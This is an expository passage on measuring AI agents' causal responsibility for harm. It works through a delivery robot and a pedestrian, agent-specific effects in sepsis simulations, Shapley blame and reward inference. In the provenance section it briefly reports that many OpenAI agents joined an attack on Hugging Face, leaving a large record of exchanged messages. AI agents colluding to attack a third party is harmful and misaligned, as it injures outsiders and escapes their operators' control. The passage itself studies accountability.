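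In one example, Alice and Bob face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Normally both defect, for a total of four years. Suppose someone changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If Alice decides by coin toss and Bob defects, the expected total rises to 4.5 years, even though the new rule is more generous, because only Alice knows about it.

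On the corner, the company might tell local residents, but not visitors, that its robots now go Slow. Residents relax and suffer an expected harm of 3, while visitors remain Careful and suffer 1. If half the pedestrians are residents, the average harm is 2 and the robot's figure for going Fast is 4 − 2 = 2. If the burden of taking care is included, residents lose 3 and visitors lose 4, so the figure is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5.

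Mishra and colleagues also cover false announcements, in which somebody tells an actor about a change and then reverses it. If the company told residents that its robots would go Slow and then ran them Fast, the residents would be Careless beside Fast robots. The false announcement alone would add 6 to the harm, raising it from 4 to 10.

### When more than one response makes sense

A with-response comparison requires a prediction of what people would do, and game theory often allows several. Hammond and colleagues give a job-market example. A worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system receives information about whether she has a degree but not whether she is hard-working. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 from getting a job, but loses 1 by getting a degree if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3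 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

In one equilibrium nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. No graduate ever applies, so the equilibrium doesn't determine whether the system would hire one. Suppose someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. Her average payoff is −1.5 if the system rejects graduates and 3.5 if it hires them. If the firm instead knows that a lottery sends half of all workers to university, a degree carries no information, so the system does best by hiring everyone, and a worker's average payoff is 4.25.

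The same ambiguity arises in the pavement example. If the robot always goes Fast, the pedestrian never has to respond to a Slow one. Both the rule in the pavement table and being Careful beside every robot are then consistent with a Nash equilibrium. The harm beside a Slow robot is 1 if she is Careful and 3 if she follows the table, so the robot's figure could be 3 or 1. Hammond and colleagues adapt a stricter condition, *subgame perfection*, to causal games. Here it requires her rule to be her best choice even in situations that never arise, which rules out the unnecessary care and leaves a figure of 1.

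A stricter condition doesn't help when several responses are equally sensible. Suppose Ann, who is frail, and Ben meet a robot on a narrow pavement. If the robot goes Fast, both stand back and the total harm is 4. If it goes Slow, only one of them has to stand back. Each would prefer it to be the other, but will stand back if the other doesn't. The harm is 1 if Ann stands back and 3 if Ben does. The harm attributed to the robot for going Fast is again 3 or 1, depending on who is predicted to stand back, but this time neither prediction involves a foolish choice.

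Changing the circumstances for everyone can also leave several outcomes possible. Mishra and colleagues imagine the job market in EffortVille, where every worker is hard-working and the firm knows it. If nobody acts at random, there are three equilibria. The worker gets the job in all of them, but her payoff is 5 in two and 4 in the third. An auditor asking how much a worker gains by moving to EffortVille could get two different answers, depending on the equilibrium.

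Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer as a set of values, one for each equilibrium. An analyst can report the highest and lowest values, say what is true in every equilibrium, or assign probabilities to the equilibria. The first two reflect the uncertainty but may leave an insurer with a range from 1 to 3. Assigning probabilities gives a single figure, but it is only as good as the evidence for those probabilities, such as how often Ann has stood back on that street before. The procedure of Mishra and colleagues picks an equilibrium at random with equal chances, which gives a number that doesn't depend on how people on a particular street tend to behave.

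An auditor may already know which equilibrium people reached in the real case. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to handle this knowledge. Under the simplicity principle, the auditor works out every decision rule afresh for the imagined case, ignoring how people behaved in the real one. Under the closest possible world principle, the auditor keeps as many of the real decision rules as possible. They use the simplicity principle for most of their paper but acknowledge that it can discard relevant information. In a dispute over an injury, the closest possible world principle seems easier to defend, because the people in the imagined case should resemble the ones who were there.

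### Effects that pass through another person

People's responses can also make an AI's alternative action look better than it was. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider the treatment of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician may override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the patient dies, and an auditor calculates that the patient would probably have lived had the AI recommended E. This difference in outcome is the *total counterfactual effect* of recommending E. But recommending E might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have overridden it and given something better. The AI would then be blamed for not making a recommendation bad enough for the clinician to override.

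The *agent-specific effect* is the part of the total that passes through the responses of chosen actors, here the clinician. Calculating it requires three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E and everybody responds naturally. The auditor notes what the clinician does at each later step.
2. The AI recommends C, as it did in reality. The auditor notes what the AI does at each later step.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its later actions from world 2, but the clinician acts as in world 1.

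The agent-specific effect is the result in world 3 minus the result in world 2. In a real case, world 2 is what happened.

The same calculation applies to the pavement example, where the robot actually goes Fast and the alternative is Slow. In world 1, the robot goes Slow and the pedestrian is Careless. In world 3, the robot goes Fast and the pedestrian is Careless, and the harm is 10, compared with 4 in world 2. Slowing down therefore adds 6 units of harm through its effect on the pedestrian's behaviour, even though it reduces the total harm from 4 to 3.

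An older tool for this, the *path-specific effect*, follows an influence along selected arrows in a causal diagram, but it compares only two worlds. In the sepsis experiments, it assigned a positive effect to a clinician who always followed the AI, although she made no decisions of her own. The agent-specific effect was zero in that case.

World 1 never happened, so the auditor has to infer what this particular person would have done. Knowing how often people in general take care isn't enough to determine that. Suppose 60 percent of pedestrians are Careful beside a Fast robot and 50 percent are Careful beside a Slow one, and this pedestrian was Careful beside a Fast robot. If everyone who takes care beside a Slow robot also takes care beside a Fast one, the chance that she would have been Careful beside a Slow one is 50/60, or 83 percent. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, only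 10 percent of pedestrians are in both, and the chance is 10/60, or 17 percent. The expected harm from a Slow robot is 1.33 in the first case and 2.67 in the second, so the robot's figure is anywhere between 1.33 and 2.67.

Triantafyllou and colleagues narrow this range to a single value with a condition called *noise monotonicity*. In their model, each actor's action depends on the situation and on a hidden random number for that decision. The actions have an order, such as Careless and then Careful, and the condition is that in any given situation a higher number never leads to an action earlier in the order. A pedestrian with a high number is then cautious whatever the robot's speed, and the answer in the example is 83 percent. The same condition applies to chance events, such as how a patient's body responds to a drug.

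They prove that the condition is enough to determine the agent-specific effect, provided the hidden numbers are independent of each other. They also show that a model satisfying the condition can reproduce any observed pattern of behaviour. This makes the condition easy to adopt, but it also means that records of what people did can't show that it is false.

### Testing agent-specific effects

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much errors in the assumptions matter in a simulation called Graph. Six simulated agents move from one starting point through three layers of three points each, and they succeed if two of them reach each of the three end points. The agents move at random between 5 and 30 percent of the time, depending on the agent. From 500 failed runs, they selected 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They then calculated how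 much of each action's effect passed through every possible group of other agents.

Because the environment was simulated, the estimates could be compared with the correct values. Misjudging each agent's probability of random movement by up to 0.05 still gave fairly good estimates, especially where the correct effect was small. Putting the actions in the wrong order could make the estimates much worse, though exactly reversing the correct order did relatively little damage. The order is therefore the more serious concern for an auditor, who can count how often pedestrians stop but cannot similarly check which actions belong next to each other in the order.

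The sepsis experiment used a simulated patient, whom the AI and the clinician had to keep alive for 20 rounds or discharge earlier. The AI chose among eight treatments, and the clinician's trust in it was set between 0 and 1. The researchers took 100 failed runs at each trust level and found 9,197 alternative actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Most of the benefit of those actions would have come from what the clinician did next, so it would have been wrong to credit the AI with the whole improvement.

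The effect passing through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero at full trust. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that an auditor could therefore use this effect to learn how much a clinician trusts an AI. They didn't know the true causal model in this experiment, so they assumed noise monotonicity. The results changed little when they tried five other orderings.

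The clinician was also a computer program. An algorithm had learned the treatments from the simulator, and a single number set how often it overrode the AI in every state. Real clinicians presumably trust an AI more for some patients than for others, and they also change their minds about it, which the method excludes. In the terms of Hammond and colleagues, each change to the AI's recommendation is post-policy. The simulated clinician responds to a different recommendation or a different patient, but never learns that the AI has improved and should be overridden less often. The 40 percent figure shows how large such effects can be in a plausible simulation, and isn't an estimate of how real clinicians behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues call for empirical studies before anyone uses the measure for accountability.

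### Dividing an effect between people and surroundings

Part of an action's total effect doesn't pass through anyone's responses. A slower robot hits less hard, and a better drug works whether or not the clinician reacts to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into a part that passes through the later actions of all the actors and a part that passes through the environment.

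Calculating each part separately and adding them gives the wrong total. On the pavement, slowing down changes the harm by 3 − 4 = −1. The part through the pedestrian's response is 10 − 4 = 6, as before, and the part through the robot's speed, if she stays Careful, is 1 − 4 = −3. These add up to 3, not −1, because her care prevents 6 units of harm beside a Fast robot but only 2 beside a Slow one.

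The paper's formula corrects this by measuring the effect of speed after she has relaxed. With a Careless pedestrian, a Fast robot does 10 units of harm and a Slow one does 3, so slowing down removes 7. Her relaxing adds 6, which gives the correct total of 6 − 7 = −1. An auditor could divide the same total just as correctly by changing the speed first, which removes 3, and then letting her relax, which adds 2.

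| Order of the changes | Through her response | Through the robot's speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She relaxes, then the robot slows | +6 | −7 | −1 |
| The robot slows, then she relaxes | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average of the two orders | +4 | −5 | −1 |

The Shapley formula gives the average when Careless is the pedestrian's reference action, with the signs reversed because the alternative is now the Slow robot. The formula in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* uses only the order in the top row. That convention is reasonable, but an operator and a claimant might well disagree about it.

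The paper's main example is a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment failed. At step 10 the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had about an 82 percent chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6 percent came through changes in the AI's and the clinician's later actions, and 54.4 percent through changes in the patient's condition.

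The paper then divides the part of the effect that passes through the actors among them as Shapley shares. Each group's coalition value is its agent-specific effect, so members of the group respond to the change while everyone else repeats their recorded actions. This is another way to specify what outsiders do, and it requires a full record of everyone's actions. In a test with 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis runs, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95 percent. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect.

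In another simulation, two software actors deliver objects to matching locations while a language model, the Planner, gives them instructions. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch. The Planner then told it to deliver the object to the green location. The actor that carried the object received the whole share of the effect, and the Planner received none because it couldn't act on the environment directly. A company that wanted to avoid blame under this rule could leave its decisions to a dispatcher that only issues instructions.

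Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose using the division to assign blame. The clinician in the sepsis example might be expected to foresee how vasopressors would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. Leaving out the part of the effect that passed through the AI would give the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the choice at step 10 instead of all of it. This is fair to someone who meets an unfamiliar machine, but it helps the operator much less, because its robots pass pedestrians all day. The operator can predict that people will relax beside slow robots and take care beside fast ones far better than any one pedestrian can predict what a robot's software will do.

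## Actions nobody recorded and costs only the person knows

An auditor has to know that the pedestrian was Careful, and that being careful cost her 3, to calculate any of the figures for the delivery robot. The robot's log records its speed but may not show whether she stopped and looked, and no sensor measures what the direct route was worth to her.

### When the log shows only the robot's speed

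Suppose the log records Fast but not the pedestrian's action. If she was Careful, the fixed-action comparison gives 4 − 1 = 3. If she was Careless, it gives 10 − 3 = 7. An auditor who thinks she was Careful with probability q gets an expected figure of 7 − 4q, which ranges from 3 to 7.

Records of more accidents may not help. Suppose pedestrians suffer an average harm of 4 over thousands of encounters with fast robots. That average could arise if everyone is Careful and still faces an expected harm of 4, or if 60 percent are Careful and unharmed while 40 percent are Careless and suffer 10 each. We therefore can't tell from the average whether the people who got hurt had taken care.

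A city that wants an average could accept this. If careful people on the second street are also safe beside slow robots, and careless ones suffer 3, the robots' average there is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, close to the 3 on the first street. But for an injured person with a claim, the figure is 3 on the first street and 7 on the second.

The average harm depends on the proportion of careful people, the harm they suffer and the harm careless people suffer, all of which are unknown. An auditor who trusted the harms in the pavement table could work out the proportion. An average of 7, for example, would mean that half the pedestrians were Careful. Even then, the auditor wouldn't know what any particular injured person did. If all collisions on that street are equally serious, careless people get hit 2.5 times as often as careful ones, so 10 of every 14 injured people had been Careless. The harms in the table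 would also have to come from meetings in which somebody recorded what the pedestrian did.

### Reporting a range

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the data and the assumptions fix it to a single value. When they only narrow it to a range, the analyst can report the range. This is called *partial identification*. The analyst lists the assumptions, considers every account of events that fits them and the data, and reports the lowest and highest values these accounts give. The range is *sharp* if every value in it comes from some account that fits, so only more data or another assumption could narrow it.

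If nothing is known about the pedestrian, the range of 3 to 7 for the expected figure cannot be narrowed. If a witness convinces the auditor that the pedestrian had probably stopped, the range narrows to between 3 and 5. Assuming that she always does what is best for herself gives exactly 3, but that figure depends on an assumption about her character.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calculates such ranges for a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. In an earlier study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both. These rates don't show what would have happened to this worker with only one exposure. If neither exposure ever protects anybody, there are five possibilities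 for what would have happened under the other exposures, and the paper's formulas limit how common each can be among such patients.

| What was enough to cause the cancer | Proportion of such patients | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two together | 66.7 to 78.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking alone, but not asbestos alone | 6.2 to 18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos alone, but not smoking alone | 0 to 12.2% | 0% | 100% |
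| Either one alone | 0 to 12.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither was needed | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

Although four of the proportions are uncertain, the average shares are not. Smoking gets 51.77 percent, asbestos gets 45.57 percent, and background causes get the remaining 2.66 percent. The uncertainty cancels because the four proportions change together. If the "either one alone" group is larger by one point, so is the "only together" group, and each single-cause group is smaller by one point. Smoking and asbestos then each gain half a point from both of the larger groups and lose one point from their own single-cause group, so their shares stay the same.

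The cancellation depends on the sharing rule. Suppose a court assigned no responsibility to either exposure in cases where either alone would have been enough, since neither was then necessary. By the same formulas, smoking's share would be anywhere from 45.7 to 51.8 percent and asbestos's from 39.5 to 45.6 percent.

If the harms in the table are read as percentage chances of the same injury, the two risk factors on the pavement would be a fast robot and a careless pedestrian. If she was Careless, the equal-sharing rule assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the robot's speed, 40 percent to her carelessness and 10 percent to the background risk. If she was Careful, it assigns 75 percent to the robot's speed and 25 percent to the background risk. Without a record of which she was, the robot's share could be either 50 or 75 percent, and the higher share goes with the lower chance of injury.

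Luo and colleagues assume that neither risk factor affects the other. That is reasonable for smoking and asbestos, but not for a pedestrian who takes care because the robot is fast. Calculating their four rates also requires a record of who was exposed to what, and nobody records whether pedestrians take care.

### Blame when the auditor doesn't know the policies

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) study how to assign blame in teams when the auditor doesn't know how the agents behave. For each state, the auditor draws up an *uncertainty set*, which contains every set of action probabilities that the evidence leaves plausible. The auditor can use confidence intervals from past runs for this. The method assumes that the agents' true behaviour is in the set.

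Their version of the Shapley value divides the team's shortfall from its best possible result. If we treat harm on the pavement as a loss to a team of two, the best possible result is a harm of 1. If the pedestrian was Careless beside a Fast robot, the shortfall is 10 − 1 = 9. The robot alone could have cut the harm from 10 to 3, and she alone could have cut it to 4, so the robot's blame is 5 and hers is 4. If she was Careful, the shortfall is 4 − 1 = 3, and the robot gets all the blame.

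An auditor who assumes a 50% chance that she is Careful would assign 4 to the robot and 2 to her. If she was Careful, both numbers are too high.

A second approach takes the behaviour in the uncertainty set with the smallest shortfall and divides that shortfall among the agents. The total blame then can't exceed the true shortfall, a property that Triantafyllou and colleagues call *validity*, but one agent may still get more blame than it deserves. Suppose either robot A or robot B dropped a box, causing a loss of 10, and the evidence fits both possibilities equally well. The method has to use one of them, and if it uses the wrong one, an innocent robot gets blamed for the whole 10.

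*Blackstone consistency*, the condition that ignorance should never raise anyone's blame, requires a third approach. The auditor calculates each agent's blame under every plausible behaviour and assigns that agent the smallest value. In the pavement example, the robot gets a blame of 3 and the pedestrian gets 0. Neither robot gets any blame for the dropped box, though one of them certainly dropped it.

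Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the three approaches in two simulations. In one, an agent steers through a grid with hazards while a second agent can override it for a small penalty. In the other, four agents move through a small network and earn a reward whenever two of them are on each level. The researchers knew the true policies, gave the auditor estimates with errors up to a chosen size, and compared the blame assigned from those estimates with the correct amounts.

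The best guess typically over-blamed agents, and more so as the errors grew. The minimum-blame method never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less and less blame in total. The favourable-behaviour method assigned more in total than the minimum-blame method but sometimes over-blamed an individual. The minimum-blame method took about 92 seconds to compute for the four agents, compared with about 2 for the best guess.

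These results matter for difference rewards because the study includes a closely related method, which scores each agent by how much it alone could have improved the result while the others kept to their policies. Once Triantafyllou and colleagues made this method Blackstone-consistent, it assigned no blame to any agent, even when the errors were fairly small.

One likely reason is that the calculation uses a shortcut because the exact minimum is hard to find. It compares the worst plausible result of the agent's alternative with the best plausible result of what the agent did. In the pavement example, it would compare a harm of 3, from Slow beside a Careless pedestrian, with a harm of 4, from Fast beside a Careful one. The robot's figure would be 1, although the fixed-action figure is at least 3 under any single account of the pedestrian's conduct.

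### The value of a missing record

The minimum-blame rule gives an operator a reason to keep poor records, because missing footage never raises the robot's blame and sometimes lowers it. If the pedestrian was Careless, the robot's blame is 5 with camera footage and 3 without it. If she was Careful, it is 3 either way. The rule also protects the pedestrian, whose blame is 0 when nobody knows what she did, but she doesn't decide what the robot records. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo supplied the car's speeds.

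Triantafyllou and colleagues, who also show that Shapley blame can fail to reward better conduct, acknowledge that assigning too little blame reduces penalties and so gives agents less reason to behave well. They argue that a team's auditor has to weigh this against the risk of blaming someone unjustly. That argument is more persuasive for software agents on one team, where the designer who wants to know who is to blame also controls the logs.

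An auditor could apply the minimum only to the pedestrian and assign the operator the largest plausible amount whenever the operator failed to record what its robot's cameras could see. The robot would get 5 and the pedestrian 0. If she had been Careful, the total would exceed the true shortfall of 3, so this rule gives up validity to remove the operator's reason for keeping poor records.

When the cause of a harm is uncertain, courts sometimes hold the party that created the risk responsible. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The victim had been exposed both at work and in the general environment, and the work exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 percent. Roughly 85 percent of people who fell ill after the same exposure would therefore have done so anyway. The court still assigned full responsibility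 to the work exposure because it had "materially increased the risk". A minimum-blame rule would have assigned it none, since the evidence was consistent with the illness happening without it.

Software agents can leave far better evidence than people do. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table of each party's responsibility for each harm. Complete records of where each contribution came from give each entry a causal basis. Without them, an auditor can fill in the table only by identifying the parties. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported how about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents left a record of over 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged.

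### What care costs her

Now suppose the camera works and the auditor knows exactly what the pedestrian did. Let c be her cost of care. Care reduces her injuries by 6 beside a Fast robot, so she takes care there if c is at most 6. It reduces them by 2 beside a Slow one, so she takes care there if c is at most 2. The with-response comparison that counts both injuries and care depends on c.

| Her cost of care | Beside a Fast robot | Beside a Slow robot | What the robot's speed costs her |
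|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Careful | Careful | (4 + c) − (1 + c) = 3 |
| 2 to 6 | Careful | Careless | (4 + c) − 3 = 1 + c |
| Above 6 | Careless | Careless | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Seeing her take care beside a Fast robot rules out only the last row, so the figure can again be anything from 3 to 7. Seeing her take no care beside a Slow robot leaves only the middle row, but the range is still 3 to 7.

The two unknowns produce the same range for different reasons. Better cameras could have recorded the hidden action, but two people with different hidden costs can behave identically even in front of perfect cameras. Someone out for a stroll might lose 2.5 by stopping for a robot, and someone late for a shift might lose 5.5. Because of the robot's speed, the first person loses 3.5 and the second loses 6.5, though their recorded injuries are the same.

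### Inferring preferences from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for estimating such hidden quantities from behaviour by looking for the reward that the person was pursuing. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), even exact knowledge of an expert's behaviour doesn't single out one reward function, because many others would make the same behaviour optimal. Researchers call the set of all these functions the *feasible set*.

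For the pedestrian who is Careful beside Fast robots and Careless beside Slow ones, the feasible set contains every c from 2 to 6. If her choices may be up to 1 unit worse than her best option, the set grows to every c from 1 to 7, and the robot's speed may leave her anywhere from 2 to 8 units worse off. *Reward Compatibility* also covers this kind of bounded error.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, summarize two older reasons for this ambiguity. The first is that behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of a person's rewards, which also made it hard to weigh the pedestrian's losses against the operator's income. They call this unproblematic because rescaling rewards doesn't change the order of preferences, but an auditor needs to know the size of a loss. The second is that the observer has seen the person in too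 few situations, and this ambiguity shrinks as the observer sees more of them.

#### Watching several people at once

Adding more people doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that would make a group's joint behaviour optimal. When actions have no later consequences, all the joint actions the group takes must have the same reward, and those it never takes can have any reward up to that level. An observer who only ever sees Fast/Careful can't tell from that whether Fast/Careless would be slightly worse or disastrous.

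The formula also assumes that the whole group shares one reward function, which suits a team. Applied to the operator and the pedestrian, it would imply that no joint action is better for the pair than Fast/Careful, even though the pedestrian loses 7 there and would lose only 3 with Slow/Careless.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) examines competitive games whose players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. The observed play determines the rewards only if it meets a condition called full rank, which roughly requires as many independent comparisons in the data as unknown quantities. Otherwise, the paper's method computes a set of rewards that fit the play.

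Behaviour can be more informative when people choose imperfectly. Assume that the logarithm of the odds that the pedestrian takes care equals η times her net benefit from it, where η measures how consistently she picks the better option. Beside a Fast robot, her net benefit is 6 − c, where c is her cost of care, so the logarithm is η(6 − c). If she takes care in 88 percent of such meetings, the logarithm is about 2, which means her cost is about 4 if η = 1 and about 2 if η = ½. Any cost below 6 fits the 88 percent rate for some value of η.

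Beside Slow robots, the formula gives η(2 − c). If she takes care in 12 percent of those meetings, the logarithm is −2, and the two equations have only one solution, η = 1 and c = 4. Her average cost from the robot's speed is then 5. This method works because the observer saw her beside robots at both speeds, but it requires her mistakes to follow exactly this pattern.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a more general version of this limit. In their setting, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with the same kind of imperfect choice, with η already known. Their example is a patrol that protects wildlife from poachers whose goals it has to infer. They construct a game in which, for some fixed size of loss, no method can guarantee the leader better than even odds of staying below it, however long the leader watches responses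 to a single policy.

They propose that the leader vary its own policy, choosing the variations that reveal the most about the follower. The loss from a poor choice then falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it. They prove that no method can do much better. On the pavement, this means running robots at different speeds to see how people react.

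Even this success may not be enough for an auditor. Bergerault and colleagues aim to learn a reward accurate enough for the leader to make good decisions, which is a weaker goal than learning the true reward. To predict whether a perfectly rational pedestrian will take care, an operator only has to learn that c is between 2 and 6. Every value in that range leads to the same predictions for Fast and Slow robots, but the harm attributed to the robot's speed can be more than twice as large at one end as at the other.

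#### People who may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann identify a further ambiguity that more observation doesn't necessarily remove. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns what the person wants into what the person does. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

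The pedestrian who stops for fast robots might want to avoid injury and be good at avoiding it. She might want to be hit but consistently choose actions that prevent it. She might have no preferences and stop out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, but an injury would be a harm to her in the first case, a benefit in the second and neither in the third.

Scientists usually handle an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, since saying that a person wants nothing and just does what she does adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes an explanation hardly any longer. A realistic account needs a great deal of detail about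 human error. For example, in experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference.

People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. An auditor can openly adopt some of them, starting with the assumption that pedestrians don't want to be hit. That rules out the absurd cases, but c could still be anywhere from 2 to 6.

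It also leaves ordinary mistakes, which can move the figure outside the range. Suppose the pedestrian believes she would lose 20 by being careless beside a fast robot, when the true figure is 10. She will then take care at any cost up to 16. If care costs her 16, the robot's speed leaves her 4 + 16 − 3 = 17 worse off. Whether the operator should answer for a loss that comes mostly from her overestimate is a moral question that watching her more closely can't settle.

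A designer can avoid picking one reward by averaging over a list of possible value functions, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do. If c is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, the pedestrian's average loss from the robot's speed is 5 and her worst-case loss is 7. The designer still needs a source for these probabilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the entries in the list could represent different people or the possible preferences of one person. The average is 5 under both readings, but if the entries are three people, one of them is certain to lose 7 and has a claim for 7. If they are three guesses about one person, her loss is uncertain and 5 is a reasonable estimate.

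### Measuring influence without preferences

Some methods work without the hidden reward by measuring how one agent's action changes what others do. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Intended Cooperation Values*, which need only the agents' policies. The idea is that a helpful action often makes a teammate more certain about what to do next. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and the other becomes much more likely to take the newly opened path.

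The method replays a joint action one agent at a time, in a random order. After each agent moves, it measures how certain the agents yet to move have become. Certainty is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, where *entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. An agent's score is the average change in the remaining agents' certainty after its move, over many orders and time steps. A second version measures how similarly the agents would act in each other's positions.

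The two versions did reasonably well on teams. Three agents had to surround an apple to pick it up. When one moved into place below it, the others became more certain and their expected rewards rose.

In a game of tag, the certainty score responded to something close to harm, but it rose instead of falling. As predators approached, the prey became more certain about what to do, presumably because they had to flee, and their expected reward fell. In the apple game, a rising score had meant help. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that the score "may signal both positive and negative contributions".

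The pedestrian with a cost of care of 4 was Careful beside fast robots 88 percent of the time and beside slow ones 12 percent of the time. Her two policies are mirror images, so she is equally certain in both cases. A robot that speeds up from Slow to Fast therefore gets a certainty score of exactly 0, even though its speed makes her worse off by 5. A robot that left her only one way out would get a high score.

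Selmonaj and colleagues present the method as a way to understand trained agents, and recommend using knowledge of the task to interpret the scores. To interpret them as harm, an auditor would already have to know whether an effect is good or bad for the person, which is what the auditor was hoping to learn. The method also requires the policies of everyone whose certainty it measures, which a developer has for software agents but nobody has for pedestrians.

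Another approach, in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), measures how much one agent's movement reduces the moves that another can make without a collision. On a pavement, an auditor could calculate this without c, using only positions and speeds, which the robot's sensors can record.

This measure at least never scores blocking somebody's way as help. Like the difference reward in the narrow doorway, it fails when two agents each block the same person completely. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest groups whose joint movement restricts a person. Without that step, an auditor might hold nobody responsible, or everyone nearby, including people who had no influence.

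Removing c from the calculation also removes the difference between a trivial restriction and a costly one. A robot that blocks a quarter of the pedestrian's possible moves gets the same score whether she was strolling or late for work. The group version assigns a person whatever responsibility for her own path remains after the others' restrictions are counted, so it would make her three-quarters responsible for where she went, even if the blocked quarter contained the only route she wanted. The 2025 paper warns that such a score measures only causal influence, and that assigning blame or liability also requires considering what the actors knew and why they acted.

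## Estimating the comparisons when people cannot be trained or experimented on

So far, the pavement table has supplied the figure for harm in every imagined case. A real auditor has no such table and must estimate each figure from experience. In a team of software agents, COMA's critic makes these estimates, and it depends on the fourth assumption, that all the agents train together under one designer.

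### What a critic learns from

In *centralized training for decentralized execution*, agents train together and later act separately. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach. His description covers any information or coordination available to the agents during learning but not afterwards, such as each other's policies or the true state of the environment. The idea grew out of older work on team decisions, in which a planner finds a solution for the whole team and then gives each member a part.

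In COMA's StarCraft battles, the critic received the positions of all units on the map, each agent's health and the time until it could fire again, and the other agents' actions.

To learn the value of a joint action, a critic needs examples of it, or of joint actions similar enough to generalize from. Agents supply these examples by exploring, which means sometimes taking actions that currently look worse. Foerster and colleagues forced their agents to explore by setting a minimum probability for every action. The minimums totaled 50 percent at the start and fell to 2 percent over 750 training games.

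Suppose a designer trained a simulated robot and a simulated pedestrian this way. Each has two actions, so every action would start with a probability of at least 25 percent. The pedestrian would take care beside a Slow robot at least a quarter of the time, and Slow/Careful would occur in at least one meeting in 16.

Larger teams can't try every joint action. With five agents and ten actions each, the starting minimum guarantees any particular joint action only about once in 3.2 million steps. Foerster and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the size of the critic, limited how many agents they could train. Most of the critic's values are therefore guesses, but training tends to correct the ones that matter. If the critic overrates a joint action, the agents drift towards it, try it and get a poor result, which corrects the critic. In a simulator, the only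 harm is some lost games.

Researchers can't tell a real pedestrian to be careless in front of a fast robot one time in four, and they have no copy of her policy. Her behavior also changes over time. COMA's convergence proof requires policies to change much more slowly than the critic learns. A designer can arrange this for software by choosing the learning rates, but can't control how quickly people get used to robots. A critic trained on last year's encounters would predict injuries as if pedestrians were still as wary as they were then.

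### Two combinations out of four

Suppose the operator's robots sometimes go Fast and sometimes Slow, and cameras record what every pedestrian does. If each pedestrian always does what is best for herself, the records contain only two of the four combinations of robot speed and pedestrian action.

| | Pedestrian Careful | Pedestrian Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Fast | 4 | Never occurs |
| Robot Slow | Never occurs | 3 |

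A fixed-action comparison for a Fast robot beside a Careful pedestrian needs the harm for Slow/Careful, which is 1. Observing more encounters wouldn't provide this value, so a critic's estimate of it would be a guess.

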